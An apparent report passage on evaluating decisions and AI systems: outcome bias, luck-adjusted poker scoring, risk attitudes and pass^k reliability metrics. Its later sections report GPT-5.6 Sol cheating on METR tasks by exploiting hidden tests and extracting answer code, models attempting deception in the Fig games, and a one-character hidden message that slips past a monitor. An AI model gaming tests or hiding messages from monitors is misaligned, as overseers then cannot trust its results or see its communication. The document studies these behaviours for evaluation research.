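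Samples as small as 20 left the size of the effect uncertain. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their hypotheses in advance and repeated the heart case online with 692 participants. Each participant saw only one version, as a judge normally would. The mean rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Cohen's $d$, the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, was 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. Aiyer and colleagues calculated values of 0.53 and 0.21 for the same two cases in the 1988 study, but they warn against comparing the figures closely because the designs differ.

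The replication also raises doubts about calling this effect a bias. Only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count, and even they rated successes higher than failures (1.71 against 0.96). Most of the others thought it proper to consider the outcome. Some may have taken the question to be about possible outcomes, which anyone judging a decision should consider. Even so, calling the effect a bias assumes the decision analysts' standard, which most of these participants did not clearly share.

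The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which basketball coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even when the loss was so narrow that it was almost uninformative. An evaluator who wants to score decisions can guard against this by rating the choice before learning the result.

### When the result is evidence

The best reply to the decision analysts is that an evaluator seldom knows everything the decider knew. Baron and Hershey accept this, and distinguish information that only the decider had, information that only the evaluator has, and information that both share. Their experiments removed the decider's private information, so the result could add nothing to an evaluation of the decision. Where private information exists, a bad result can be a sign that the decider ignored a warning, and they remark that we don't usually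 set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well.

The 200 days of deliveries show that one failure can reveal a lot about a courier's decisions even when one success reveals almost nothing. Suppose the evaluator knows which road a courier took and when he arrived, but not the forecasts. It considers him equally likely to be a courier like A, who ignores forecasts, or one like C, who follows them. If it then learns that he got stuck on the motorway, the odds become 10 to 1 that he ignores forecasts, because A gets stuck on 40 of the 200 days and C on only 4. A noon delivery by motorway would barely change the odds, because A makes 160 of them and C makes 156.

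The result is evidence only because of what it implies about the missing forecast. If the evaluator finds that day's forecast and it was bad, the evaluator already knows that the courier ignored it, and the jam adds no evidence. If the forecast was good, the courier did nothing wrong.

Results can also correct the evaluator's own probabilities. If A took the motorway on 40 bad-forecast days and arrived by noon on 20 of them instead of the expected 4, the forecasts' 90% would look far too high, and A's habit of ignoring them would look much more sensible. Results are especially useful when the system has a reason to misreport what it knew, because a courier can more easily lie about whether he saw the forecast than about whether he made the delivery.

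### Taking out the luck

If the evaluator knows the probabilities of the chance events, it can use the result and still remove much of the luck. Researchers developed this approach for games, above all for poker, where luck can hide a large difference in skill. In 2015 four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. They won by more than 9 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per 100 hands, a huge margin by professional standards. Even so, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance, according to *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), which introduces a better way to score such matches.

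The basic step is to estimate how much each chance event helped the player, and subtract it. Let $c$ be the event that occurred, such as the card dealt, and let $w(c)$ be an estimate of the player's prospects after it. The corrected score is

$$\hat{U}(h) = U(h) + \sum_{c'} P(c')\, w(c') - w(c).$$

The sum that the evaluator adds is the mean of $w(c)$ before the card is dealt. A lucky card makes $w(c)$ larger than this mean, so the correction lowers the score. When the card is unlucky, the correction raises the score. Over many hands the correction averages zero, even if the estimates are poor.

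Courier A's ordinary days, without forecasts, show the effect. The chance event is whether the motorway is clear (probability 0.8) or jammed (0.2).

| Estimated prospects: clear, jammed | Score on a clear day | Score on a jammed day | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 10 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 9, 1 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 10, 0 (exact) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1, 9 (backwards) | 11.6 | −6.4 | 8 | 7.2 |

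The mean is 8 in every row. Good estimates reduce the spread, and bad ones increase it. With exact estimates, a single day is enough.

AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) adds two refinements. First, good poker players randomise some of their choices, so a player can also be lucky in the action that comes up. If the evaluator knows the player's strategy, it can correct for this luck just as it does for the cards. Second, an opponent who cannot see the player's private cards would have acted the same way whatever they were. The evaluator can therefore score the hand for all the private cards the player might have held, weighted by how likely the player was to reach that point with each. Burch and colleagues prove that the result remains unbiased. This makes the scoring fairer as well as more accurate, because a player cannot raise the expected score by playing to suit the method.

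*AIVAT* reports a test of the technique on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a program played against itself. The standard deviation per hand was 25.96 chips when counting only winnings, 21.29 when correcting only for the cards, and 8.10 with AIVAT. Since the number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, AIVAT cuts that number by a factor of just over ten. The reduction was smaller when the estimates fit less well. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker, it was 99.8% when the program played against itself and the estimates came from the same strategy, but 75% against an opponent that called or raised at random. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the technique worked even better for DeepStack, another poker program, than in the million-hand test.

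The correction can change the verdict on a match. Pluribus, a program that played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The standard error, the typical distance between such an average and the true mean, was 88, so the loss could have been luck. With AIVAT, the figure became a gain of 48, with a standard error of 25. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, accept that result but use the same hands to show how an evaluator could abuse the method. By choosing the estimates $w$ after seeing the data, they made all 14 players, Pluribus included, appear to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. Other choices let them "prove" that any given player had won, or that the same player had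 lost. The mean is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the evaluator fixes the estimates before seeing the hands.

Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands where the estimates are uncertain. They report that this requires 43% fewer hands than their unweighted estimator, at the risk of some bias. Their standard errors imply that it requires about 27% fewer hands than simply counting winnings.

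Poker suits these methods because everyone knows the probabilities in a shuffled deck. The probabilities of traffic jams are less certain. If the evaluator wrongly believes that jams occur on 30% of days, exact estimates of the prospects based on that belief will give A the same corrected score of 7 every day, and that score will be wrong by a point.

Luck-adjusted scoring can measure either a policy or a decision, depending on how far back the evaluator corrects for luck. On A's lucky morning, the forecast was bad, so his expected score on the motorway was 1, but the road was clear and he scored 10. Correcting for the clear road gives $10 + 1 - 10 = 1$, which is the quality of his choice. The bad forecast was itself bad luck for a courier who always takes the motorway, since his expected score is 9.75 after a good forecast and averages 8 over both forecasts. Correcting for the forecast as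 well gives $1 + 8 - 1 = 8$, the expected score of his policy. An evaluator who wants to judge the decision should correct only for luck that came after A chose.

### Credit for what would have happened anyway

A good result may also owe little to the system because it would have happened anyway. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, where they define control in a way that covers people, companies and governments, so that they can say what humans might lose as AI spreads. By their definition, an entity is in control if it can set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and can reliably achieve them. In this report's terms, the entity is the agent, and it achieves its goals using a system.

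The definition depends on reliability, so one missed goal need not mean a loss of control. Engineers who set a target of 95% uptime for a machine expect it to be down 5% of the time. If the shopkeeper's goal is delivery by noon on at least three days in four, A meets it with 80%, and she does not lose control of her deliveries each time the motorway jams. Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide how much reliability is enough.

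They also exclude goals that people would reach by doing nothing. The sun rises every day, but humanity does not control the sunrise. An evaluator who gave a system 10 points for each sunrise would be scoring the solar system. To find out how much of a score the system is responsible for, the evaluator has to compare it with the score when the system does nothing:

$$C(\pi) = V(\pi) - V(\pi_0),$$

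where $\pi_0$ is the policy of inaction. In the original example a parcel that nobody takes scores 0, so the couriers' contributions equal their scores. Now suppose that the customer walks past the shop every evening and will pick up the parcel if it is still there. Inaction then scores 7. B, who also delivers in the evening, contributes nothing. A contributes 3 on clear days, but on jammed days the parcel is stuck in his van and he costs the shopkeeper 7. His average contribution is 1.

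Subtracting the same baseline from both couriers' scores doesn't change their ranking, but it does affect whether the shopkeeper should pay either of them. It also matters when an evaluator compares couriers in towns where different numbers of customers collect their own parcels. Chin and colleagues also require that chance alone should not account for the success, which suggests a second baseline, a system that acts at random. In the coin-guessing game from *Universal Intelligence*, a player who wins a third of the rounds has done no better than one who guesses at random.

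The meaning of "doing nothing" is sometimes unclear. A courier who has not set out does nothing by leaving the parcel in the shop. If the courier is already on the motorway, doing nothing could mean letting go of the wheel, which is such a bad baseline that almost any driving would score well against it. The evaluator should therefore specify the inactive policy from the start of the trial, before it sees any scores.

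A single trial can also make a useful system look idle. On a night without burglars, a watchman is right to stay in his chair, but he contributes nothing because the shop would have been just as safe without him. If burglars come one night in a hundred and he prevents a loss of 1,000 each time, he is worth 10 a night on average.

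## The case for counting the spread and the worst trials

The watchman who prevents a loss of 1,000 one night in a hundred contributes as much on average as an assistant who saves the shopkeeper 10 every night by turning off the heating. But if a loss of 1,000 would close the shop, the watchman is worth far more to her. On this view, two systems with equal averages can serve an agent unequally well, because she experiences individual trials rather than their average.

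Part of this complaint is only about the scores, since $U$ can already reflect how much the agent dreads a large loss. The complaint is harder to answer when trials build on one another, or when the agent accepts every score but still objects to averaging them.

### A hundred bets instead of one

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson examined a reassurance often given to people who worry about spread, that luck evens out in the long run. He had offered some lunch colleagues a bet on one coin toss that would win them \$200 or lose them \$100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would gladly take 100 such bets.

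| | Mean gain | Standard deviation | Worst case | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet | \$50 | \$150 | −\$100 | 50% |
| 100 bets | \$5,000 | \$1,500 | −\$10,000 | 0.04% |
| 100 bets at a hundredth of the stakes | \$50 | \$15 | −\$100 | 0.04% |

The colleague was thinking of the last column. Samuelson replied that an expected-utility maximiser must also consider how bad the unlikely losses are. He proved that someone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the sequence could reach must also refuse the whole sequence. After 99 rounds, the colleague would rather not play the hundredth, whatever he has won or lost, so 100 bets are worse for him than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on back to the single bet, which he has already refused.

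The theorem assumes that the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth. Samuelson warned in a footnote that if single bets become acceptable to a person as he gets richer, a long sequence may be worth taking. Ross (2009) likewise argues in *Adding Risks* that accepting long runs of good bets can be consistent with expected utility. But getting richer doesn't always help the colleague's case. Karl Whelan, another economist, finds that people whose aversion to risk falls with wealth accept a given number of bets only above some level of wealth, and that this level rises with the number of bets, so they would need to be richer to accept a hundred bets than to accept one.

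Samuelson thought his colleague really wanted the arrangement in the third row. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its largest possible loss, whereas sharing the same ships among more owners makes each owner safer. An evaluator's average score similarly becomes more certain with more trials because the evaluator divides the total by the number of trials. Over 100 days, courier A's average score has a standard deviation of only 0.4, but his total score has a standard deviation of 40. Whether the shopkeeper minds a swing of 40 points depends on her objectives, not on the precision of the average.

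Samuelson also rejected the rule of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. Under this rule you would choose A over B, because A does better on 80% of days, but you would also accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. The rule can also produce a cycle, so an evaluator who ranks systems by head-to-head wins could find no winner. Suppose X brings a small gain slightly more often than a large loss, Y brings nothing, and Z brings a small loss slightly more often than a large gain. X beats Y more than half the time and Y beats Z more than half the time, but Z beats X about three times in four.

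### When results multiply

Wins and losses in Samuelson's bets are added together, but in many other cases each result changes the size of the next one. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) describes a gamble on a fair coin that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The mean of the two factors is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so a typical player loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round.

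If each player starts with \$1, the mean after 100 rounds is about \$131, while the median is about half a cent. Only about 14% of players finish with more than \$1. About 1% finish above the mean, and they account for roughly 98% of it.

The figure of \$131 is an *ensemble average*, the mean over many players who each play once. A *time average* follows one player over many rounds. Peters and Gell-Mann call a quantity ergodic if its expected value stays constant and its time average converges to that value. If the player instead won 50 cents or lost 40 cents each round regardless of her wealth, her average change per round would converge to the expected 5 cents. With the multiplying gamble, the corresponding quantity is the change in the logarithm of wealth:

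$$g = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.6 \approx -0.053.$$

Peters and Gell-Mann propose judging gambles by this kind of long-run growth instead of expected wealth. They criticise a decision-theory textbook for its advice that readers should repeat any game with a favourable expected value because their money is bound to increase.

The spread causes the shrinkage. If the player stakes only a quarter of her wealth each round, heads multiplies her total by 1.125 and tails by 0.9. Expected wealth grows more slowly, by 1.25% a round, but a typical player gains about 0.6% a round instead of losing 5%.

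An evaluator who treated each round as a separate trial and averaged the growth factors would get 1.05 and badly misjudge the gamble. The rounds are not separate trials, just as the letters in a sorting machine that jams are not. Treating all 100 rounds as one trial fixes that mistake, but the mean final wealth is still \$131, so the evaluator also has to ask what each level of final wealth is worth to the agent.

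### The economists' reply

Economists have long had an answer to that question. If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, a 1% chance of a fortune need not make up for near-certain ruin. The economist Roger Farmer points out in *The Peters Paradox* that a person whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would refuse Peters's bets, because her expected change in utility is −0.053, the same as the growth rate above.

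Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, accept this correspondence and extend it to other ways in which wealth can evolve. They show that for many processes, an expected-utility maximiser with the right utility function chooses exactly as a growth maximiser would. In standard economics that function expresses the agent's preferences, but in their theory her circumstances determine it. On their account, a wage earner with no savings has additive wealth and should maximise the mean, while an investor has multiplicative wealth and should maximise the mean logarithm.

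Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, shows how this matters for an investor who divides her wealth between a safe asset with return $r_0$ and a risky one with expected return $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$. With a standard family of utility functions, expected utility theory puts the following share in the risky asset:

$$\theta = \frac{\mu - r_0}{\gamma \sigma^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ measures the investor's aversion to risk, and it is always 1 for a growth maximiser. If the risky asset has an expected return of 7% and a volatility of 20%, and the safe asset returns 2%, the growth maximiser invests 125% of her wealth in the risky asset, borrowing the extra 25%. An investor with a $\gamma$ of 2.5 invests 50%. A neutral evaluator who scored both investors by growth would replace the second investor's objectives with different ones.

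Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, add that expected utility theory makes no assumption about averages over time. They give an example in which growth is a poor guide. One process divides \$10,000 by 1,000 in each of three rounds, which leaves less than a cent. Another multiplies it by 10 each round, except for a 1-in-10,000 chance of multiplying it by $10^{-200{,}000}$. More than 99.9% of the time, the second process ends with \$10 million, yet the first has the higher expected growth rate because the multiplier in the rare disaster has such a large negative logarithm.

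The example is less damaging than it looks, because Peters and Adamou's criterion concerns what happens after enough rounds, and over 100,000 rounds the disaster would almost certainly happen. The example also counts against logarithmic utility, which leads to the same strange choice. But expected utility theory, unlike a strict rule of growth maximisation, lets the agent use another utility function.

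Researchers disagree about the evidence on how people choose. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) reports that people were more averse to risk when gambles multiplied their wealth than when gambles added to it, as the growth theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues object that the payment rules make the result hard to interpret. The experimenters played out only 10 of each participant's 312 choices, picked at random, and capped the final payment at about \$560. Participants had more difficulty working out their prospects when gambles multiplied their wealth, which alone might have made them more cautious.

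### Caution about the gamble itself

So far, a suitable $U$ has been able to absorb every worry about spread. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described choices that no $U$ can explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out a version with four lotteries, which fit a draw from 100 tickets:

| | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
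|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | \$0 | \$5 million | \$0 |
| Lottery 2 | \$1 million | \$1 million | \$0 |
| Lottery 3 | \$0 | \$5 million | \$1 million |
| Lottery 4 | \$1 million | \$1 million | \$1 million |

Most people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2, and lottery 4 to lottery 3. But the 89 tickets in the last column pay the same in lotteries 1 and 2, and the same in lotteries 3 and 4. If the chooser ignores them, as the independence condition requires, the two choices become identical. With the utility of \$0 set to 0, the first preference requires $0.10\,u(5) > 0.11\,u(1)$, where amounts are in millions, and the second requires the opposite.

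The encyclopedia compares two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup for certain than a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory has to explain both choices by saying the second cup is worth less, which is false of the second drinker. Explaining all caution this way also has odd consequences for larger bets. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse an even chance of losing \$100 or winning \$110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing \$1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

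The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, proposes treating attitude to risk as a separate part of what a person wants. In her example, a man considers joining a start-up. It has a 20% chance of an outcome worth 1 to him, 50% of 4, 29% of 6 and 1% of 7. The expected utility is 4.01, slightly better than a stable job worth 4. The same total comes from starting with the worst outcome and adding each improvement, weighted by the chance of getting at least that far:

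$$1 + 0.8 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 1 = 4.01.$$

Buchak lets each person decide how much the less certain improvements should count. If $u_1, \dots, u_m$ are the utilities from worst to best, and $P_i$ is the probability of doing at least as well as outcome $i$, the *risk-weighted expected utility* is

$$\mathrm{REU} = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{m} r(P_i)\,(u_i - u_{i-1}).$$

The risk function $r(p)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $p$ does. When $r(p) = p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious man with $r(p) = p^2$ values the start-up at 3.10 and takes the stable job, while a bolder man with $r(p) = \sqrt{p}$ values it at 4.88.

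The rule $r(p) = p^2$ also permits the Allais preferences. If someone values \$1 million at 1 and \$5 million at 2, her scores for the four lotteries are 0.020, 0.012, 0.990 and 1, so she prefers lottery 1 to lottery 2 and lottery 4 to lottery 3.

Courier A's score under this rule is $0.8^2 \times 10 = 6.4$, below B's 7. But the evaluator must check how the shopkeeper arrived at the 7. If she said that a sure evening delivery was as good as a 0.7 chance of a noon delivery, the number already includes her caution. On Buchak's theory, her true value for an evening delivery would then be $0.7^2 \times 10 = 4.9$, and A would still rank higher. The ranking reverses only if 7 measures how much she values an evening delivery apart from any gamble.

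Some expected-utility theorists answer Allais by describing the outcomes more fully. Someone who gets nothing from lottery 3 also regrets having passed up a certain million, so that outcome is worse than getting \$0 in lottery 1. This removes the contradiction, but the theory risks becoming empty if any convenient difference in feeling can count as a different outcome.

The most widely discussed objection to theories like Buchak's concerns choices made in stages. Suppose the woman with $r(p) = p^2$ who prefers lottery 4 to lottery 3 learns, before she commits herself, that her ticket is one of the 11 outside the last column. She must now choose between a certain \$1 million, worth 1, and a 10-in-11 chance of \$5 million, worth 1.65 by her rule, so she switches to the gamble. If she always waits for this information, she will end up following lottery 3, which she ranked below lottery 4. She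 would even have reason to pay not to be told. An expected-utility maximiser never has this problem. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson defends independence by appeal to choices in sequence. Buchak maintains that no such argument shows that expected-utility maximisation is the only rational policy.

A neutral evaluator can apply either theory without deciding which is right, but it needs to know which one describes the shopkeeper. If she weights risk as Buchak allows, the evaluator needs $r$ as well as $U$, and a rule that scores each state sequence separately leaves out part of what she wants.

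### Other ways to summarise the trials

An evaluator can also report the spread and the bad results directly, as Duffey (2026) proposes for AI systems in *Admissibility Alignment*. Besides the mean and variance of repeated simulated trials, he estimates how often the system violates a constraint and how bad its worst trials are. He measures the worst trials with *conditional value at risk*, the average loss over a chosen percentage of trials with the highest losses. With scores instead of losses, it is the average of the lowest scores.

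| Summary | Courier A | Courier B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | 7 |
| Standard deviation | 4 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 7 |
| Mean of the worst 20% of days | 0 | 7 |
| Mean of the worst 50% of days | 6 | 7 |
| Chance of delivering by noon five days running | 0.33 | 0 |
| Chance of delivering the same day five days running | 0.33 | 1 |

The last two rows assume that jams on different days are independent. A succeeds on all five days with probability $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. B never meets the noon deadline and always meets the evening one, so which courier is better depends on which deadline defines success.

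The standard deviation is a poor measure of danger because unusually good results increase it too. The courier who turns off the motorway on jammed days never does worse than B, yet his scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 and B's have a standard deviation of 0. The minimum reflects only the worst result, but it doesn't reflect how likely that result is. A courier who failed once in 10,000 days would get the same 0 as A. Samuelson mentions people who choose by the worst possible loss. They would refuse his bet however many times he offered it, because the largest possible loss grows with every toss even as the chance of losing anything falls almost to zero.

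The tail mean is a compromise between the minimum and the mean. As the fraction of days it covers rises, A's score climbs from 0 to 8 and passes B's 7 when the fraction reaches two-thirds. Mathematically, the tail mean is a special case of Buchak's formula. For a fraction $w$, the risk function is zero for improvements with a probability of $1-w$ or less, then rises in a straight line to 1. Someone who reports the worst 20% has therefore chosen a strong attitude to risk, whether or not the agent shares it. (Failures too rare to appear in the trials will not affect the estimate at all.)

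Duffey combines these figures by first excluding policies that are inadmissible, meaning that their violation rate or tail loss is not below a set threshold. The evaluator then ranks the rest by expected utility. If the shopkeeper's only limit is one missed delivery in ten days, A is inadmissible with a 20% miss rate, so B wins. If she tolerates one in four, both are admissible and A wins on the mean. She may find such limits easier to state than a full set of scores, but they make her preferences change abruptly at the threshold. Under the one-in-ten limit, a courier who misses 10.1% of deliveries is excluded however good the rest of his work is, while one who misses 9.9% is still considered.

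### One success or an unbroken run

The table's last rows use a summary that has become common in tests of AI systems, where each trial usually just passes or fails. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ do. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

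For courier A and the noon deadline, pass@5 is 0.9997 and pass^5 is 0.33. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) calls the first measure an upper bound on success under repeated attempts and the second a lower bound on consistent performance.

Pass@k suits an agent who can try many times, recognise a success and discard the rest, as a programmer can with code that either passes its tests or fails them. Pass^k suits tasks where every attempt counts. *CHI-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on healthcare administration, treats pass^3 as the meaningful figure because the work must succeed on every case. It estimates both measures from $n$ trials of a task, of which $c$ succeeded:

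$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The benchmark then averages each result over its tasks. The second formula gives the fraction of all groups of $k$ trials that contain only successes. If A delivered by noon on 8 of 10 days, 56 of the 252 groups of five days would contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 would be 0.22. The true value is 0.33, so ten trials give only a rough estimate.

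τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k in 2024. As *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes it, an AI system deals with a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and must follow rules such as the refund policy. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recalls that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that period, succeeded on 61% of attempts at the shop tasks, but its success rate was only 25% when all eight attempts had to succeed.

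The gap remains wide in newer models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave AI systems 507 business tasks and 20 attempts at each:

| Model | At least one success in 20 | Estimated chance of 20 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.89% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.35% | 10.93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.79% | 22.00% |

Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, but Claude Opus 5 led on pass^20 with 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single attempts, with 58.31%, and second on pass^20, with 46.89%. If Astra had the same 58.31% chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only about one task in 50,000. Its much higher pass^20 means that it almost always succeeds on some tasks and usually fails on others. A firm that can tell these tasks apart can give Astra the ones it reliably completes and leave the rest to its staff, which it could not do if Astra's failures were random.

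*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, reports that GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of the 48 tasks in one category at least once in three attempts, but only 31% on all three. In another category, GPT-6 Astra's two figures were equal, so it solved each task either on all three attempts or on none.

Pass^k is a harsh measure for an agent who benefits from each success separately. It gives a courier who misses one of five daily deliveries the same zero as one who misses all five, though the shopkeeper would much prefer the first. The measure fits best when one failure spoils the whole set, as a missed connection spoils a journey.

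The required success rate also changes how capable a system appears. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes at a given rate. In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. In June the Forecasting Research Institute put the model's 80% horizon at about 3 hours. *Beyond pass@1* objects that such horizons do not show how results vary when a model repeats the same task. A model that always solves the same half of the 16-hour tasks would have the same 50% horizon as one that solves each of them half the time. If all tasks of a given length had the same, independent chance of success, an agent who needed five tasks done without a failure would succeed about one time in three with 3-hour tasks and one time in 32 with 16-hour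 tasks.

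## The case for looking beyond the sequence of states

The mean, the tail average and pass^k all summarise scores, and each score depends only on the states in the record. An agent may also care which acts produced those states, why the system chose them, and what it tried and failed to do. The record may omit other facts that matter to her. On this view, an evaluator can correctly apply the shopkeeper's scores of 10, 7 and 0 and still give the top score to a courier she would dismiss.

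### How the system got there

Suppose a courier delivers by noon despite a traffic jam because he drove on the hard shoulder, which the shopkeeper forbids. The record lists only when the parcel left and when it arrived, so the day scores 10. If she would rather have no delivery than one made that way, the score is too high by at least 10 points.

METR (2026) met this problem in June, when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon refers to human working time, not how long the model can run. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed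 the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

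METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it believed the model was not far ahead of its best rivals.

Suppose a system solves 4 of 10 tasks honestly, fails 2 honestly and cheats on the other 4. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Discarding the runs may not be neutral, because the remaining tasks will tend to be easier. A system is likely to cheat most on tasks it finds hard. In METR's case, discarding left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

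How to count cheating depends on what the agent wants to know. A firm that forbids cheating should count it as a failure, because the model did not do the work on the firm's terms. Someone who wants to know what the model can do needs to know whether it could have solved those tasks honestly, which none of the three figures shows. All three also depend on how much of the cheating METR caught. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may be due to the test rather than the model.

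### Why it acted

In 1785 Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else because a reputation for honesty is good for trade. Kant thought the act had no moral worth, even though the child pays a fair price. Similarly, two couriers who slow down outside a school can produce identical state sequences even if one does it to protect the children and the other because there is a speed camera.

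The shopkeeper could care about the drivers' motives for two reasons. She may want the children to be safe, and each driver's motive helps predict what that driver will do when the camera breaks. The evaluator can get the same information without knowing anyone's motives, by running trials on a road with no camera. Or she may value the motive itself, as people value a visit from a friend less if they learn somebody paid for it. Trials on other roads can then provide evidence about the motive, but good driving on all of them would not give her everything she wants.

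Much of the disagreement over motives in scoring is about which of these reasons applies. An agent who only wants good results needs a wider range of trials, while one who values the motive itself needs different objectives that include a score for acting well for the wrong reason.

### Attempts that fail

Suppose a courier tries to break into every parcel he carries, but the lock holds 95% of the time, and he then delivers the parcel by noon. The chance that 20 parcels all arrive intact is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, so an evaluator who records only arrivals will give him a perfect average over 20 days more than a third of the time. An evaluator who sees the scratches on the lock can detect the attempts on the first day. Failed attempts can also count in a system's favour. An evaluator who records only arrivals gives a courier who sets out and finds the bridge closed the same 0 as one who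 stays in bed, though most employers would treat them differently.

Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026), in *Fig*, measure attempts separately from their results. Fig is a program that builds or alters text games to give AI models an opportunity for a chosen behaviour, such as betrayal or cooperation. Each episode gets separate labels for whether the model attempted the behaviour, whether it fully carried out the defining act, and whether that act had its intended effect. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, played 204 scenarios three times each, with instructions to play to win. On average across six behaviours, they attempted the behaviour in 45.2% of episodes.

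The separate labels matter because the behaviours fail at different stages. The models attempted exploitation, such as using a loophole in the rules, in only 30.3% of episodes, but often succeeded once they tried. They attempted sustained deception in 54.8%, and the numbers fell sharply from attempt to execution and again from execution to success. An evaluator who counted only successful deceptions would therefore badly underestimate how often the models tried to deceive. (These figures do not show how often the models deceive people in ordinary use, since the designers chose games that would tempt them. In the cases that allowed a comparison, the alterations raised the attempt rate by 10.9 percentage points over an unaltered game.)

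Fig uses evidence from mechanical checks and a judge. Mechanical checks are short programs that inspect the state of the game, such as the points each player has earned. The judge is another AI model, which compares the whole episode with a written description of the behaviour. Fig records the behaviour if a mechanical check finds it. Otherwise, Fig relies on the judge, because mechanical checks cannot recognise every form of a behaviour.

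Both the judge and human reviewers make mistakes. On one set of 57 episodes, the judge's labels for attempts agreed with a human reviewer's 86% of the time. Two human reviewers agreed on 17 of 20 cases. There would be far fewer disputes about arrival times. Success was also hard to label. In Avalon, a game of hidden roles, the judge found 15 completed acts of cooperation but only 2 successes, mostly because the cooperating player was later assassinated and the judge interpreted a "beneficial" outcome as winning.

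Even a correct label may not show what the model meant to do. In a game called Lantern Berths, a model misread the number of players in a berth as a payoff and concluded that an ally had betrayed it. Its later attempts to recruit partners followed from this mistake, but they could easily look like a deliberate plan to someone who saw only the moves.

### What the record leaves out

A record can also omit things that happened in plain sight. If a courier leaves a customer's gate open and the dog runs away, a record of times and parcels won't include it. The omitted detail can be very small. In one of the games in *Fig*, a sender sees a hidden fact that is either 0 or 1 and has orders not to reveal it, and a monitor watches for messages that depend on it. The only permitted messages are "Received." and "Received!", and the receiver interprets the exclamation mark as a 1. A log showing only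 that the sender acknowledged each message would omit all the secret communication.

### Writing acts and reasons into the state

The formal reply to all these examples is that the evaluator has used too small a state. Nothing in the definition of $U$ restricts a state to times and places. Let $m_t$ be the contents of the system's memory at step $t$, including whatever plan it is following, and define an enlarged state

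$$\tilde{x}_t = (x_t,\; a_{t-1},\; m_t).$$

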